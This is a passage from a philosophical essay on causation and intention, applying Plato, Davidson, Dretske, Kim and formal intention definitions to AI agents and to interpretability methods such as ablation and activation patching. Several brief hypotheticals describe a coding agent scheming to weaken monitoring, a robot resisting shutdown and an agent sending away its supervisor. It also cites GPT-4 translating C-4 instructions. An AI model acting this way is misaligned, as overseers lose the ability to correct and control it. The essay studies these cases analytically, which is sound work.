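In Plato's *Phaedo* (1914 translation), Socrates, in an Athenian prison under sentence of death, tells his friends how a book by Anaxagoras disappointed him. Anaxagoras had written that mind arranges all things, so Socrates expected to learn why it was best for the earth to be flat or round. Instead he found explanations in terms of air, ether and water.

Socrates compares this to explaining why he is sitting in prison by describing his body. His bones are hard and have joints, and his sinews can tighten and relax, so he can sit with his legs bent. But he says the real causes are that the Athenians thought it best to condemn him and that he thought it best to stay and accept the penalty. If he had thought it better to escape, he would have gone to Megara or Boeotia long ago with the same bones and sinews.

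Socrates admits that he could not do what he thinks best without bones and sinews. He complains that people who call them the cause confuse the cause with "the thing without which the cause could never be a cause". This is an early version of the distinction between causes and enabling conditions, although the Greek word for "cause" is broader than ours. *Causes in Plato's Phaedo* translates it as "cause", "explanation" or "reason why", so Socrates may be talking about what makes his staying intelligible as much as what produced it.

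Bailey (2014) lists the bones-and-sinews answer alongside other explanations that Socrates rejects, such as the claims that things become two because somebody adds one to another, or because somebody divides one thing. Socrates objects that these two claims explain the same result by opposite processes. The bones-and-sinews answer has the reverse fault, since it would fit opposite results equally well. Noam Chomsky made a similar complaint about modern science in a 1996 passage quoted in *Behavioral Science and the Cause-Effect Trap*. He wrote that a grammar describes the mechanisms behind the form and meaning of his sentence, but does not explain how he chose to form it, or why.

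The argument works only against a description of the body that leaves out the state of its parts at the time. Socrates mostly lists what his parts can do, and that list fits staying and fleeing equally well. But if he had been about to flee, his nerves and muscles would have been in a different state. A physiologist who knew enough could presumably work out from the state of every nerve and muscle that he would stay.

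A neural network's *weights*, the numbers that training fixes, are likewise the same whether it warns an investor or complies silently, so listing them cannot explain why it did one rather than the other. But the weights, the input and the activations on that run together determine the output, apart from any random choice between words.

The complete description still seems to omit the fact that Socrates would have escaped if he had thought that was nobler than staying. A person could follow every step of the description without noticing this. Modern philosophers disagree about whether the missing information concerns an additional cause or the same cause described differently.

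### Reasons as causes

In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Donald Davidson's article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) with overturning this consensus. Davidson said that a person's reason for acting consists of a favourable attitude towards some kind of action and a belief that their action is of that kind. A man may want to lose weight, believe that exercise will help, and exercise, yet do it only because a friend asked him to. Davidson argued that if the man instead exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight, his desire and belief caused him to do it.

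Hart and Honoré argued that reasons differ from ordinary causes. If someone gives up his wallet because of a threat, it does not follow that he would do so again in the same circumstances. Davidson replied that a reason can cause an action even if no strict law connects them when we describe them as a reason and an action. The law might apply only when we describe the same events in other terms, such as physical ones.

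On Davidson's account, Socrates's judgement is one of the causes of his staying, so we cannot avoid the causal question by citing an agent's aims. If the invented agent had both a harmful file and a request to warn, asking which was its reason is partly asking which caused the warning, and we could not settle that with the but-for test.

Fred Dretske gave reasons a different causal role in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. In *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, Lockery and Stich (1989) illustrate this role with a garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. The heat is the *triggering cause*. We can also ask why the thermostat is connected to the door rather than the furnace. Perhaps the owner wanted to let the dog out in warm weather. The *structuring cause* is whatever arranged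 the system so that this trigger has this effect.

Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. At first, some state of its brain indicates that the light is on but does not make it press the lever. As the rat learns, the state comes to cause the pressing because it indicates that the light is on. Dretske says that the state thereby acquires the function of indicating the light, which makes it a simple belief. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, he argues that biological events trigger behaviour, but facts about what a state represents can be structuring causes of it.

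Dretske's account seems to fit trained networks well. If training had rewarded the invented agent for warning about harmful files but not about others, a state that indicated harm might have come to control its warnings. The file would then trigger the warning, and the state's indicating harm would explain why the file led to a warning rather than silent compliance. Ludwig (1993) points out in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* that a structuring cause works by bringing about a condition that the effect needs. So on Dretske's account, what a state means helps explain why the enabling machinery exists in that form.

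Ludwig thinks the account fails. If we learned that a man had existed for only five minutes, we could still explain what he did by his reasons, although he would have no history of learning. A network that received the same weights by chance would raise the same problem. Ludwig also objects that the brain state acquires its function only once it controls the movement, so having that function cannot explain how it came to control the movement. It came to do so because it indicated the light before it had any such function.

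People investigating an incident have another reason to want more than Dretske offers. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports a common criticism that he explained why one type of state causes one type of movement, but not how the meaning of a state matters on a single occasion.

According to Daniel Dennett, we can predict what a system will do from its physical make-up, from what its designer built it to do, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He calls the third method the *intentional stance*. If it reliably predicts a system's behaviour in many situations, for Dennett the system really has beliefs and desires, whatever its parts are like.

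Dennett imagined Martians who can use physics to predict every movement a stockbroker makes as he orders some shares. They might still fail to see that he could have placed the order with quite different finger movements or sounds and had the same effect on the market. The intentional stance captures this pattern. But it adds nothing to our predictions about the invented agent, because we can already make them all from the one-line rule. Whether we call the harm part of the agent's aim would then be largely a matter of convenience.

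### If the mechanism is enough, what is left for the aim to do?

Davidson held that every mental event is also a physical event. If Socrates's judgement is an event in his brain, and that event kept him in prison, then his judgement did too. But it may have done so only because of its physical properties. *It Is What You Think* quotes Dretske's comparison with a brick that was made in Hoboken and breaks a window. Where the brick was made is irrelevant to why the window broke. *Functional Explanations* (2014) similarly objects to Davidson's view that if psychological descriptions are irrelevant to the causal explanation, it is hard to see how having a particular reason can count as causing the action. *An Idle Threat* (Raymont 1999) rejects the charge, which it associates with Jaegwon Kim and others, that Davidson's view gives mental properties no causal role.

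Kim developed the worry into the *exclusion argument*, which he directed at philosophers who say that mental states depend on physical states but are not identical to them. In terms of aims, it runs as follows:

1. An aim is not identical to the physical state that realises it, meaning the state in which the aim consists on that occasion.
2. That physical state is enough to produce the action.
3. If one thing is enough to produce an event, nothing else causes it, except when the event has two independent causes, like the two bullets from the firing squad.
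4. The aim and the physical state are not independent causes, because having the state brings the aim with it.

It follows that the aim does not cause the action. On Dretske's account, the two explanations don't conflict because they explain different things. Neuroscience explains why my arm rose, while my reasons explain why a certain brain state makes my arm rise. Ludwig rejects that solution but also thinks the original worry is misplaced.

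Christian List and Peter Menzies attacked the third step in 2009. They used an idea close to the proportionality of Yablo's pigeon example. On their account, a cause has to make a difference, which involves two conditions:

- If the cause is present, the effect occurs.
- If the cause is absent, the effect does not occur.

Suppose that the invented agent aims to inform the investor, and that either of two patterns of activation, $N_1$ and $N_2$, could realise this aim. On this occasion $N_1$ occurred, but if it had not, $N_2$ would most likely have occurred instead.

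| Candidate cause | If present | If absent | Makes the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aim of informing the investor | warns | complies silently | yes |
| Pattern $N_1$ | warns | $N_2$ occurs, so it still warns | no |

The detailed physical state $N_1$ is enough to produce the warning, but the warning does not depend on it. The aim is also enough to produce the warning, and the warning does depend on the aim. So a physical state can be sufficient for an action without excluding the aim as a cause, and in this case the aim excludes $N_1$ as a cause.

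The result would change if small changes to $N_1$ removed the aim. The agent would then comply silently without $N_1$, so both $N_1$ and the aim would make the difference. List and Menzies conclude that whether one level excludes the other depends on the facts of the case. A researcher could look for some of those facts by replacing the activations with those from a different harmful file and checking whether the agent still gives the warning.

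A defender of Kim could reply that we should describe the mechanism more broadly. "$N_1$ or $N_2$" also passes both tests, and it mentions only activations. The reply from proportionality would then show only that our description of the mechanism was too narrow. That reply also gives us no reason to set S aside, because S makes a difference in List and Menzies's sense too. Their argument seems to me a good answer to the claim that aims can *never* cause anything, but it assumes that the system has an aim, and it does not show that the rest of the mechanism is a mere condition.

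### Defining intention for artificial agents

To apply the view to the invented agent, we need a way to identify which outcomes it was aiming at. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, extend a structural model with probabilities that represent the agent's beliefs and a *utility function*, which gives a number for how good each outcome is for the agent. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have taken the action had the action made no difference to that outcome.

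Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this definition. For a single action, their basic test is whether another action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to produce the same outcome. If $a$ is what the agent did, $a'$ an alternative, $o$ the outcome and $u$ the expected utility, then the agent intended $o$ if

$$u(a) \le u(a' \text{ with } o \text{ guaranteed})$$

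In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he could get the money without the fire, he would not start it, so he intended to get the money. He would still burn down the garage if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

An agent may act for more than one reason. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man called Louis who plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. He would still plant it if only one of them were going to die anyway. Both definitions therefore allow us to suppose that several outcomes are guaranteed together, as long as we include no more than it takes to remove the agent's motive. Louis would lose his motive only if both deaths were guaranteed, so he intended both.

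The agent's rule contains no utilities, so we have to invent some. Suppose the agent assigns a utility of 5 to the investor learning of the harm and −2 to going against its instructions. A supervisor would intercept any warning before it arrived. The normal instruction is to polish the email and say nothing, but a direct request replaces that instruction.

| Situation, with S working | Utility of warning | Utility of silent compliance |
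|---|---|---|
| H and U, no request | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0 |
| H or U missing, no request | −2 | 0 |
| H and U, with a request | 5 | −2 |
| H or U missing, with a request | 0 | −2 |

An agent that always chose the option with the higher value would follow the original rule exactly. In the original run, warning was worth 3 and silent compliance was worth 0. If the investor were guaranteed to learn of the harm anyway, silent compliance would be worth 5 and the agent would no longer warn, so the agent intended the investor to learn of it. The warning also made the email longer, but that was a side effect, because guaranteeing a longer email would leave silent compliance at 0.

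This gives S, H and U different roles. The harm (H) is part of the content of the aim, because the agent wanted the investor to know about it. The lack of supervision (U) affects only whether a warning would achieve the aim. S is not part of the aim or of the comparison between the two actions. Aditya and Gerson draw a similar distinction between motivating and enabling factors.

When there is also a request, the agent resembles Louis. If we guarantee only that the investor learns of the harm, the value of silent compliance rises from −2 to 3, which is still less than 5. If we guarantee only that the agent counts as having carried out the request, the value rises to 0. If we guarantee both, it rises to 5, and the agent has no reason left to warn. So the agent intended both outcomes.

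An enabling condition can also be one of the agent's goals if the agent brings it about. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that has to stay switched on to fetch coffee. If it resists being switched off, it intends to stay on as a means to fetching the coffee. In the original run, the agent happened to be unsupervised, but if it had sent the supervisor away so that it could warn the investor, it would have intended U as well.

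The answer also depends on what we compare the action with. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If we compare the job with having none, he took it both to earn the money and to impress her. If we compare it with a second job that pays the same and pleases his parents, he took it only to impress her. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the alternatives the *reference set*, and accept that people may disagree about which to include. The reference set plays much the same role as the contrast in a why-question.

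Ward and colleagues criticise part of the earlier definition because it lets an agent intend something it cannot influence. Suppose an algorithm aims to keep a user watching videos, and its best outcome is that he falls asleep with the app on. The earlier definition implies that the algorithm intends him to "watch" in his sleep, although it cannot make him fall asleep. Under the later definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision was an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Intending an outcome is then a special way of causing it, as Davidson would have expected.

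### A lamp with the same rule

The utilities in the table were invented, and others would fit the rule equally well. For example, the agent might not care whether the investor learns anything, but get a utility of 5 whenever it receives credit for exposing harm and a supervisor would otherwise have taken that credit. It would make the same choices in all sixteen combinations of the four factors, but the harm would matter to it only as an opportunity to earn credit.

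A device with no aims could follow the rule too. Imagine a porch lamp that lights if its power is on (S) and either something moves (H) while it is dark (U) or somebody presses a switch (R). We would probably say that movement turned the lamp on and that darkness only allowed it to. But the lamp has no aim, so we cannot always be relying on an aim when we separate H from U. Here we may separate them because the movement came last, as Mill suggested, or because of the designer's purpose.

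Ward and colleagues also offer a definition based on behaviour alone. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. They apply it to agents that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels where the coin was at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still went to the far right, so getting the coin was not by itself enough to explain its behaviour. Agents that had trained with coins in many places changed course.

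This definition could distinguish the agent that wants the investor to know from the one that wants credit. If the investor had already heard about the harm from a journalist, the first agent would have no reason to warn him, while the second might still warn him. But one can't tell from the rule or the four factors what would happen in that case.

The behavioural definition is also easy to satisfy. A thermostat leaves the heating off if sunshine has already warmed the room, so it would count as intending to warm the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may ascribe intentions to a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent. They prove that it agrees with the definition based on beliefs and utilities if the system always chooses the best action, however its situation changes, and changes its behaviour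 only when it gains by doing so. Real models may not meet those conditions.

The definition can also give the wrong result when the change gives the system new information. Ward and colleagues describe an exchange in which the language model GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, the model refused. A naive reading of the definition implies that the model had intended to teach him, but it more likely refused because the extra sentence made it clearer what the instructions were for.

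Better evidence of an aim comes from what a system does when its usual method fails. In 1890 the psychologist William James compared Romeo with iron filings that move towards a magnet. The filings press against a card placed in their way, but Romeo finds another way to reach Juliet if a wall separates them. If the invented agent was aiming to inform the investor, it might telephone him if its email bounced, or translate the warning if he could not read English. It should also stop trying to reach him once he knew.

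A programmer could write a separate rule for each of these cases, so no single change of method proves that the system has an aim. The evidence would be stronger if the system changed methods many times, if the obstacles were unlike anything in training, and if the methods had little in common except their result. Researchers who test models' motives look for such patterns, and signs of planning inside a network could also be evidence of an aim.

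The invented agent, as its rule defines it, cannot provide this evidence because sending a warning is its only way to inform anyone. The aim that made H part of its reason and U merely an opportunity came from the utilities we gave it.

The laboratory's coding agent has many more options, so its aim matters in practice. If it was confused, locking the file would prevent the same mistake there. If it was scheming to weaken the monitoring, the lock would block only one method, and the agent might look for another.

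## Whether removing a part of a network shows that the part caused the behaviour

The laboratory cannot look up its coding agent's aim, but it can remove parts of the network and see whether the agent still writes the bug. If removing a part stops the bug, the bug depended on that part, so this kind of removal, called ablation, is a but-for test inside the network. Like any but-for test, it picks out parts that the agent needs for everything it does and misses parts whose work another part can take over. Unlike other but-for tests, it also requires researchers to choose what to put in the removed part's place, which is a further difficulty.

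### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Suppose the invented agent is a neural network with one part for each factor, and call the parts S, H, U and R as well. Part H has an activation of 6 when the file shows harm and 4 when it does not, and later parts treat anything above 5 as harm. One file in ten is harmful. To remove H on a harmful file, a researcher has to replace the 6 with some other number, and there are three common choices:

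- *Zero ablation* uses 0. It asks what the agent does if the part contributes nothing.
- *Mean ablation* uses the part's average over many inputs, here 4.2. It asks what the agent does if the part makes its usual contribution but no longer responds to this file.
- *Resample ablation* uses the part's activation on another input chosen at random, here 4 nine times in ten. It asks what the agent does if the part carries information about some other file.

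H never produces a 0 in ordinary use. If the warning disappears after a zero ablation, the agent may have lost the information about harm, or the later parts may have malfunctioned because they don't normally receive a 0 from H. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, says that researchers generally consider zero ablation unprincipled unless 0 is the part's default value.

Averages can be unnatural too. Mueller repeats Neel Nanda's example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, a combination that never occurs. The average also depends on which inputs the researcher includes. If nine files in ten were harmful, H's average would be 5.8, later parts of the network would still respond as they do to harm, and the agent would go on warning. The researcher might then conclude that the agent did not need H to warn.

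Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these substitutes on one scale. They take two inputs that differ only in the respect they care about, such as a true statement and a false one. Let $m$ be the midpoint between the part's activations on the two inputs, $\Delta$ the second activation minus the first, and $v$ the substitute. The *dose* is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

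A dose of +1 leaves the part unchanged, and −1 gives it the value from the other input. At 0, the part's value favours neither input. For H on a harmful file, with a harmless file as the other input, $m$ is 5 and $\Delta$ is −2.

| What replaces the 6 | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Average, nine files in ten harmful | 5.8 | +0.8 |
| Average, half the files harmful | 5 | 0 |
| Average, one file in ten harmful | 4.2 | −0.8 |
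| Activation on a harmless file | 4 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −5 |

Zero ablation therefore removes the information that the file is harmful and also moves H five times as far from the midpoint as a harmless file would.

Choosing a substitute is much like choosing a contrast. Researchers who use the value from a harmless file are asking why the agent warned about this file rather than treating it as harmless. Mean ablation is closer to the normality view, since it replaces what happened with what usually happens. Resample ablation resembles Icard and Knobe's proposal that people sample alternatives and draw the normal ones more often. *The Neuroscience Lens*, an online guide to testing claims about circuits, recommends stating the type of ablation as part of the claim. "The agent needs H" and "H caused the warning" are both incomplete unless researchers specify which cases they are comparing.

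### Parts that every behaviour needs

If a researcher uses a substitute that works well, removing each part has the same effect as taking away the factor it stands for.

| Part removed | Warning about a harmful file, unsupervised | Silent compliance with a harmless file |
|---|---|---|
| S | lost | lost |
| H | lost | kept |
| U | lost | kept |

A researcher who measured only warnings would get the same result for all three parts and could not rank them. Also measuring silent compliance would distinguish S from H and U, but not H from U.

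Parts like S exist in real networks. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set to zero just one of the roughly seven billion weights in the language model Llama-7B. The model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%, and its *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next word, rose from 5.7 to 1,211 on one collection of text. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights instead, some larger than this one, lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

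The intact model completed "Summer is hot. Winter is" with "cold", at a probability of 81%. Without the *super weight*, its top choice was "the", at 9%. The weight therefore passes the but-for test as a cause of "cold", but it would also pass for almost any other sensible answer. It produces one enormous activation, with the same size and position for every prompt. Among other things, this activation makes very common words such as "the" less likely. When the researchers restored the activation by hand without restoring the weight, accuracy recovered only to about 50%, so losing the activation accounts for part of the damage.

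The weight and its activation are the same for every prompt, so they cannot explain why the model wrote "cold" rather than "hot". Mackie would place them in the causal field, the background conditions. Waters would not count them as actual difference makers, however much damage removing them does.

Later work confirms the finding for some models and limits it for others. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, removed the weights that Yu and colleagues had located in five models, and all five collapsed. In five other models, they removed weights chosen by size alone, with no measurable effect. How important a super weight appears also depends on what researchers measure. In OLMo-7B, removing super weights raised perplexity about 4,400-fold but lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test only from 73% to 61%.

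Subramanian and colleagues then tested whether training these weights would improve a model. When they trained only the weights they had identified as super weights in OLMo-1B, its accuracy on the same test dropped from 61% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers instead raised accuracy to 64%. Yu and colleagues did find that making a super weight somewhat larger improved accuracy, but only very slightly. Hitchcock's idea that we identify causes to find things worth changing therefore gives little support to calling the super weight the cause.

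Larger parts can play a similar role. Some models divide their neurons into blocks called experts and use only a few experts for each word. According to *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B makes the model produce repetitive and uninformative text. Qin et al. (2026), in *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs*, report that masking three to ten neurons can destroy a model's language ability. They interpret the layers that contain these neurons as bottlenecks that a great deal of information has to pass through.

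A second behaviour helps only if the researcher chooses it well. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the chip in an early Atari games console, which has 3,510 transistors. Engineers understand this chip completely, so it was a good test of neuroscientists' methods. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game, so a careless reader might conclude that the chip had transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

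Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two digits, and a transistor can matter to one game and not another because only the first needs its operation. Each of the three games they used as behaviours combined many operations. They suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation at every step.

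### Parts whose loss other parts hide

Removing a part can also make little difference even when that part was contributing to the behaviour. The best-known early example is the indirect-object circuit, which GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, uses to supply the name "Mary" at the end of a sentence in which John gives her a drink. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found that some attention heads, which they called name movers, copy the right name into the output. When they ablated the name movers, other heads that had contributed little, which they named *backup name movers*, began copying the name.

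In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues described a similar pattern in whole layers. When they ablated one attention layer of a language model, later layers partly made up for the loss. They called this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. Researchers detect it by removing a layer's contribution and measuring how the influence of every later layer changes. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) uses this method and also finds the effect emerging in toy models.

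Mueller compares backup heads to Billy's rock. In the agent that checks for a request first, the harm in the file is also a backup, because it triggers the warning only when the request does not.

Mueller says that single ablations would find the part that produced the behaviour in such a case and miss only the backup. That seems right when the backup restores only some of the lost behaviour, as the later layers did in the Hydra effect. In the invented agent, the backup restores all of it, so removing either R or H alone doesn't change the behaviour, and a researcher who relied on single ablations would miss both.

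These early findings did not explain how other parts compensate. In 2024, Cody Rushing and Nanda found that several things contribute to *self-repair*, the general name for such compensation, and concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have one explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one. On their account, the compensating part was already counteracting the removed part before the removal, and no part switches on to replace what is missing.

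Suppose that a core part adds 4 to the score for the right answer, a later part responds by subtracting 2, and the rest of the network adds 1, for a total of 3. If researchers remove the core part's signal, they lose the 4, but the −2 goes too, and the score falls only to 1. It looks as if the later part had made up half the loss, although it only stopped pushing the other way. Ahmad and colleagues call such a part a *counterweight*. They describe the contribution of a later part $r$ as a straight line:

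$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the dose given to the core part, $\text{own}_r$ is what the later part contributes regardless of the core's signal, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the later part responds to that signal. A counterweight has a negative $\gamma_r$. In the example, $\text{own}_r$ is 0 and $\gamma_r$ is −2, so the later part subtracts 2 at the normal dose, adds nothing at a dose of 0, and adds 2 at a dose of −1.

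Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four language models that had to judge statements true or false. Of 81 later directions in the networks that the core could affect, 68 responded reliably to its signal, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. They fitted each line using three doses, then tested it at two doses in between. The lines predicted the new results fairly well, which is more likely if the parts respond in proportion to the loss than if they switch on once the loss is large enough. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach fitted the account, and all seven were counterweights.

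The researchers chose the 81 directions because their weights were visibly related to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. The three heads that did not fit may also reflect other kinds of self-repair. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* reports that in one vision model, the amount of compensation depended on what the missing block had computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

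An idle backup and a counterweight would both look like replacements after an ablation, but we can tell them apart by removing each from the intact network. Removing an idle backup leaves the behaviour unchanged, whereas removing a counterweight strengthens it. A laboratory that tried to stop the behaviour by disabling a counterweight, because it had seemed to "take over" after the ablation, would strengthen the behaviour instead.

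Mueller describes another way to miss a cause, even when no repair occurs. As with the two bullets, two neurons might each be enough to drive a third close to its maximum. If both are active, removing either one hardly changes the third, and a researcher might conclude that neither matters. In 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model, because parts that influence the same output usually add to one another's effects, and each part's contribution can then be detected.

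Measuring only the final output can hide causes too. Mueller describes a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. His survival depends on his ducking, and his ducking depends on the boulder, but he would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, removing an early part of a network can change a later part that matters, yet leave the output the same. When Mueller studied how a small model continues numbered lists, he measured the activation of one intermediate feature instead of the next word, and found earlier features that detected numbers and increasing sequences. The original circuit had left these out.

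### Restoring a part and corrupting a part

Activation patching can run in two directions. In a *corrupting* patch, the kind described at the start, researchers run the clean input but give one part its value from the corrupted input. A *restoring* patch does the reverse, running the corrupted input with one part's value taken from the clean input. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of a model given the prompt "The capital of Germany is". If researchers insert one part's activation from "The capital of France is" and the model answers "Paris", that part carried enough information to change the answer.

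A corrupting patch therefore tests whether the behaviour needs the part's clean value, and a restoring patch tests whether that value is enough to bring the behaviour back, given the rest of the corrupted run. The two tests can give opposite results, depending on how the parts combine. In the table, nobody has made a request in either run of the first row, and nobody is supervising in either run of the second.

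| Parts | Clean input | Corrupted input | Corrupt either part alone | Restore either part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H and U | harmful file, unsupervised | harmless file, supervised | warning stops | still no warning |
| H or R | harmful file, with request | harmless file, no request | warning continues | warning appears |

When the agent needs both parts, corrupting patches identify both and restoring patches identify neither. When either part would be enough, the results reverse. A researcher who used only one kind of patch would therefore miss the parts that only the other kind can identify. Mueller recommends using both, as Heimersheim and Nanda had suggested earlier in 2024. Where there is no natural pair of inputs, he proposes ablating a part when it is active and activating it when it is not.

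Restoring and corrupting parts of the network can together identify a sufficient set in Mackie's sense. In the first row, restoring H alone does not produce a warning, but restoring H and U together does, and corrupting either one stops it. H is therefore an insufficient but necessary part of a sufficient set, and the second row shows that another sufficient set was possible.

S does not appear in the table because it has the same activation on both inputs, so patching it changes nothing. The pair of inputs thus serves as Mackie's field, and patching cannot identify anything constant across the pair as a cause. This usefully excludes S, but it also means that a researcher who chose two unsupervised inputs would never find U.

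### Why patching and ablation disagree

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching and ablation measure different quantities. The proof concerns a simplified network. Each part adds its contribution to a running total without affecting the other parts, and the decision depends on whether the final score is above or below zero. The researcher patches values from one input, the donor, into a run on another input, the receiver. For any part,

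$$\text{change from patching} = \text{influence on the score} \times (\text{activity on donor} - \text{activity on receiver})$$

$$\text{change from ablation} = -\,\text{influence on the score} \times \text{activity on receiver}$$

Patching measures how much the part differs between the two inputs, while ablation measures how active it is on one of them. The size of one measurement does not limit the size of the other.

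Khemais constructs a case in which patching any single part changes the decision but ablating any single part does not. In a version with two parts, each part has an influence of 1, an activity of 1 on the donor and an activity of −½ on the receiver. Nothing else contributes, so the receiver's score is −1. Patching one part adds 1½, which raises the score to ½ and reverses the decision. Ablating one part adds only ½, so the score stays below zero. A researcher could therefore conclude that each part controls the decision or that neither matters, depending on whether they had only the patches or only the ablations.

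In the opposite case, S has an activity of 3 on both inputs, so patching it changes nothing, but ablating it changes the score by three times its influence. The super weight's enormous activation is roughly like this, since it is the same on every prompt.

Khemais points out that a network with no repair mechanism can therefore produce results that people attribute to self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues also explain such results without a part that switches on, but in their account later parts respond to earlier ones, which Khemais's simplified network excludes. When one part does affect another, the two formulas are no longer exact. Khemais tested the theory by removing 39 combinations of parts from small transformers trained on an artificial task. The more the parts interacted, the worse the simplified model predicted the result. The first 14 combinations seemed to show a clean threshold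 below which the theory worked, but that threshold disappeared when he added the other 25.

Researchers may be able to use the disagreement. Khemais describes work by Guo and colleagues that pairs the two kinds of intervention to distinguish a part that carries task-relevant content from one whose removal merely degrades the computation. This is close to the distinction between instructive and permissive causes.

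### What a successful patch allows researchers to claim

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about networks into three levels, following Pearl. The lowest level concerns correlation, such as whether an activation tends to accompany refusals. The next concerns the average effect of changing the activation. The highest concerns a particular case, such as whether changing the activation would have made the model refuse *this* prompt. Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one.

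On their account, a successful patching experiment shows that changing certain parts is enough to shift the model's behaviour, on average, over the prompts tested. Researchers often then call those parts "the mechanism", which also implies that the behaviour needs them and that no other parts could have produced it. The experiment shows neither, because another route through the network might produce the same behaviour. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could suggest more than the evidence supported. They had to guess what verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" meant, and they attribute the result to unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

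The distinction between the second and third levels matters when a laboratory has to explain a single incident. If ablating a part lowers the rate of bugs from 8% to 2% over a thousand prompts, that supports a general claim, but it does not show that the part caused the bug the laboratory found. Unlike doctors or historians, investigators of networks can rerun the same input with everything else unchanged. If the software makes no random choices, they can apply the but-for test to the incident itself. They still have to decide what to put in the part's place and whether to let later parts respond to the change.

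### Double dissociation, random parts and joint ablations

A *double dissociation* is a stricter version of measuring a second behaviour. Neuropsychologists look for one injury that impairs one ability but not another, and a second injury with the opposite pattern. In the agent, removing H stops unrequested warnings about harmful files but not requested warnings about harmless ones. Removing R stops the requested warnings but not the unrequested ones. So neither part is needed for all warnings. Removing S stops both kinds, so S cannot be part of a double dissociation between them.

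*The Neuroscience Lens* extends the test to a grid with one row for each circuit and one column for each task. Each cell records how much removing that circuit impairs that task. If removing a circuit impairs only its own task, the circuit is a candidate for explaining that task, but if removing it impairs every task, it is probably a bottleneck. According to the guide, studies of networks most often skip this check.

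Double dissociation suits the view that the cause is the factor that controls which outcome occurs, because it excludes parts that only let the network produce something. But it is only as good as the researcher's choice of behaviours, as the Donkey Kong transistors show. It also cannot separate H from U unless some behaviour of the agent needs one and not the other. Suppose the agent also answers questions about whether a file describes harm. Removing H would ruin those answers and removing U would not. This would show that the two parts do different jobs, but not that one caused the warning and the other was only an enabling condition.

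*Random-part baselines* compare removing a chosen set of parts with removing the same number of parts at random. If removing ten chosen heads lowers accuracy by 30 points and removing ten random heads lowers it by 28, the chosen heads matter little more than random ones. Yu and colleagues made a similar comparison when they removed 7,000 other large weights. *Size-Matched Nulls* uses a stricter test, disturbing the same block by the same amount but in a way unrelated to what the block had computed. If that does equal damage, the original removal showed only that the network is sensitive to disturbance in that block.

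Any view that starts from dependence, including the equal-status view, can use a baseline of this kind, because it checks what the behaviour depended on. But it does not exclude bottlenecks. The super weight passes easily, since removing almost any other weight does far less damage.

*Joint ablations* remove several parts together. When the agent has both a harmful file and a request, they can reveal the pair of H and R, which counts as a cause under Halpern's 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. They are also useful for Mackie's account, because they can uncover a second sufficient set that single ablations miss. Ahmad and colleagues found that, in the three of their models that had two core parts, changing both parts affected more of the later directions than changing either one. At low doses, the effect of changing both was larger than the sum of the two separate effects.

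Testing parts in combination has the drawback that there are so many combinations. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, and current models are far larger. Mueller suggests *greedy search* as a compromise, in which researchers keep the most important part found so far and look for the best one to add. This works badly when two parts matter only together, because neither seems important on its own at the first step.

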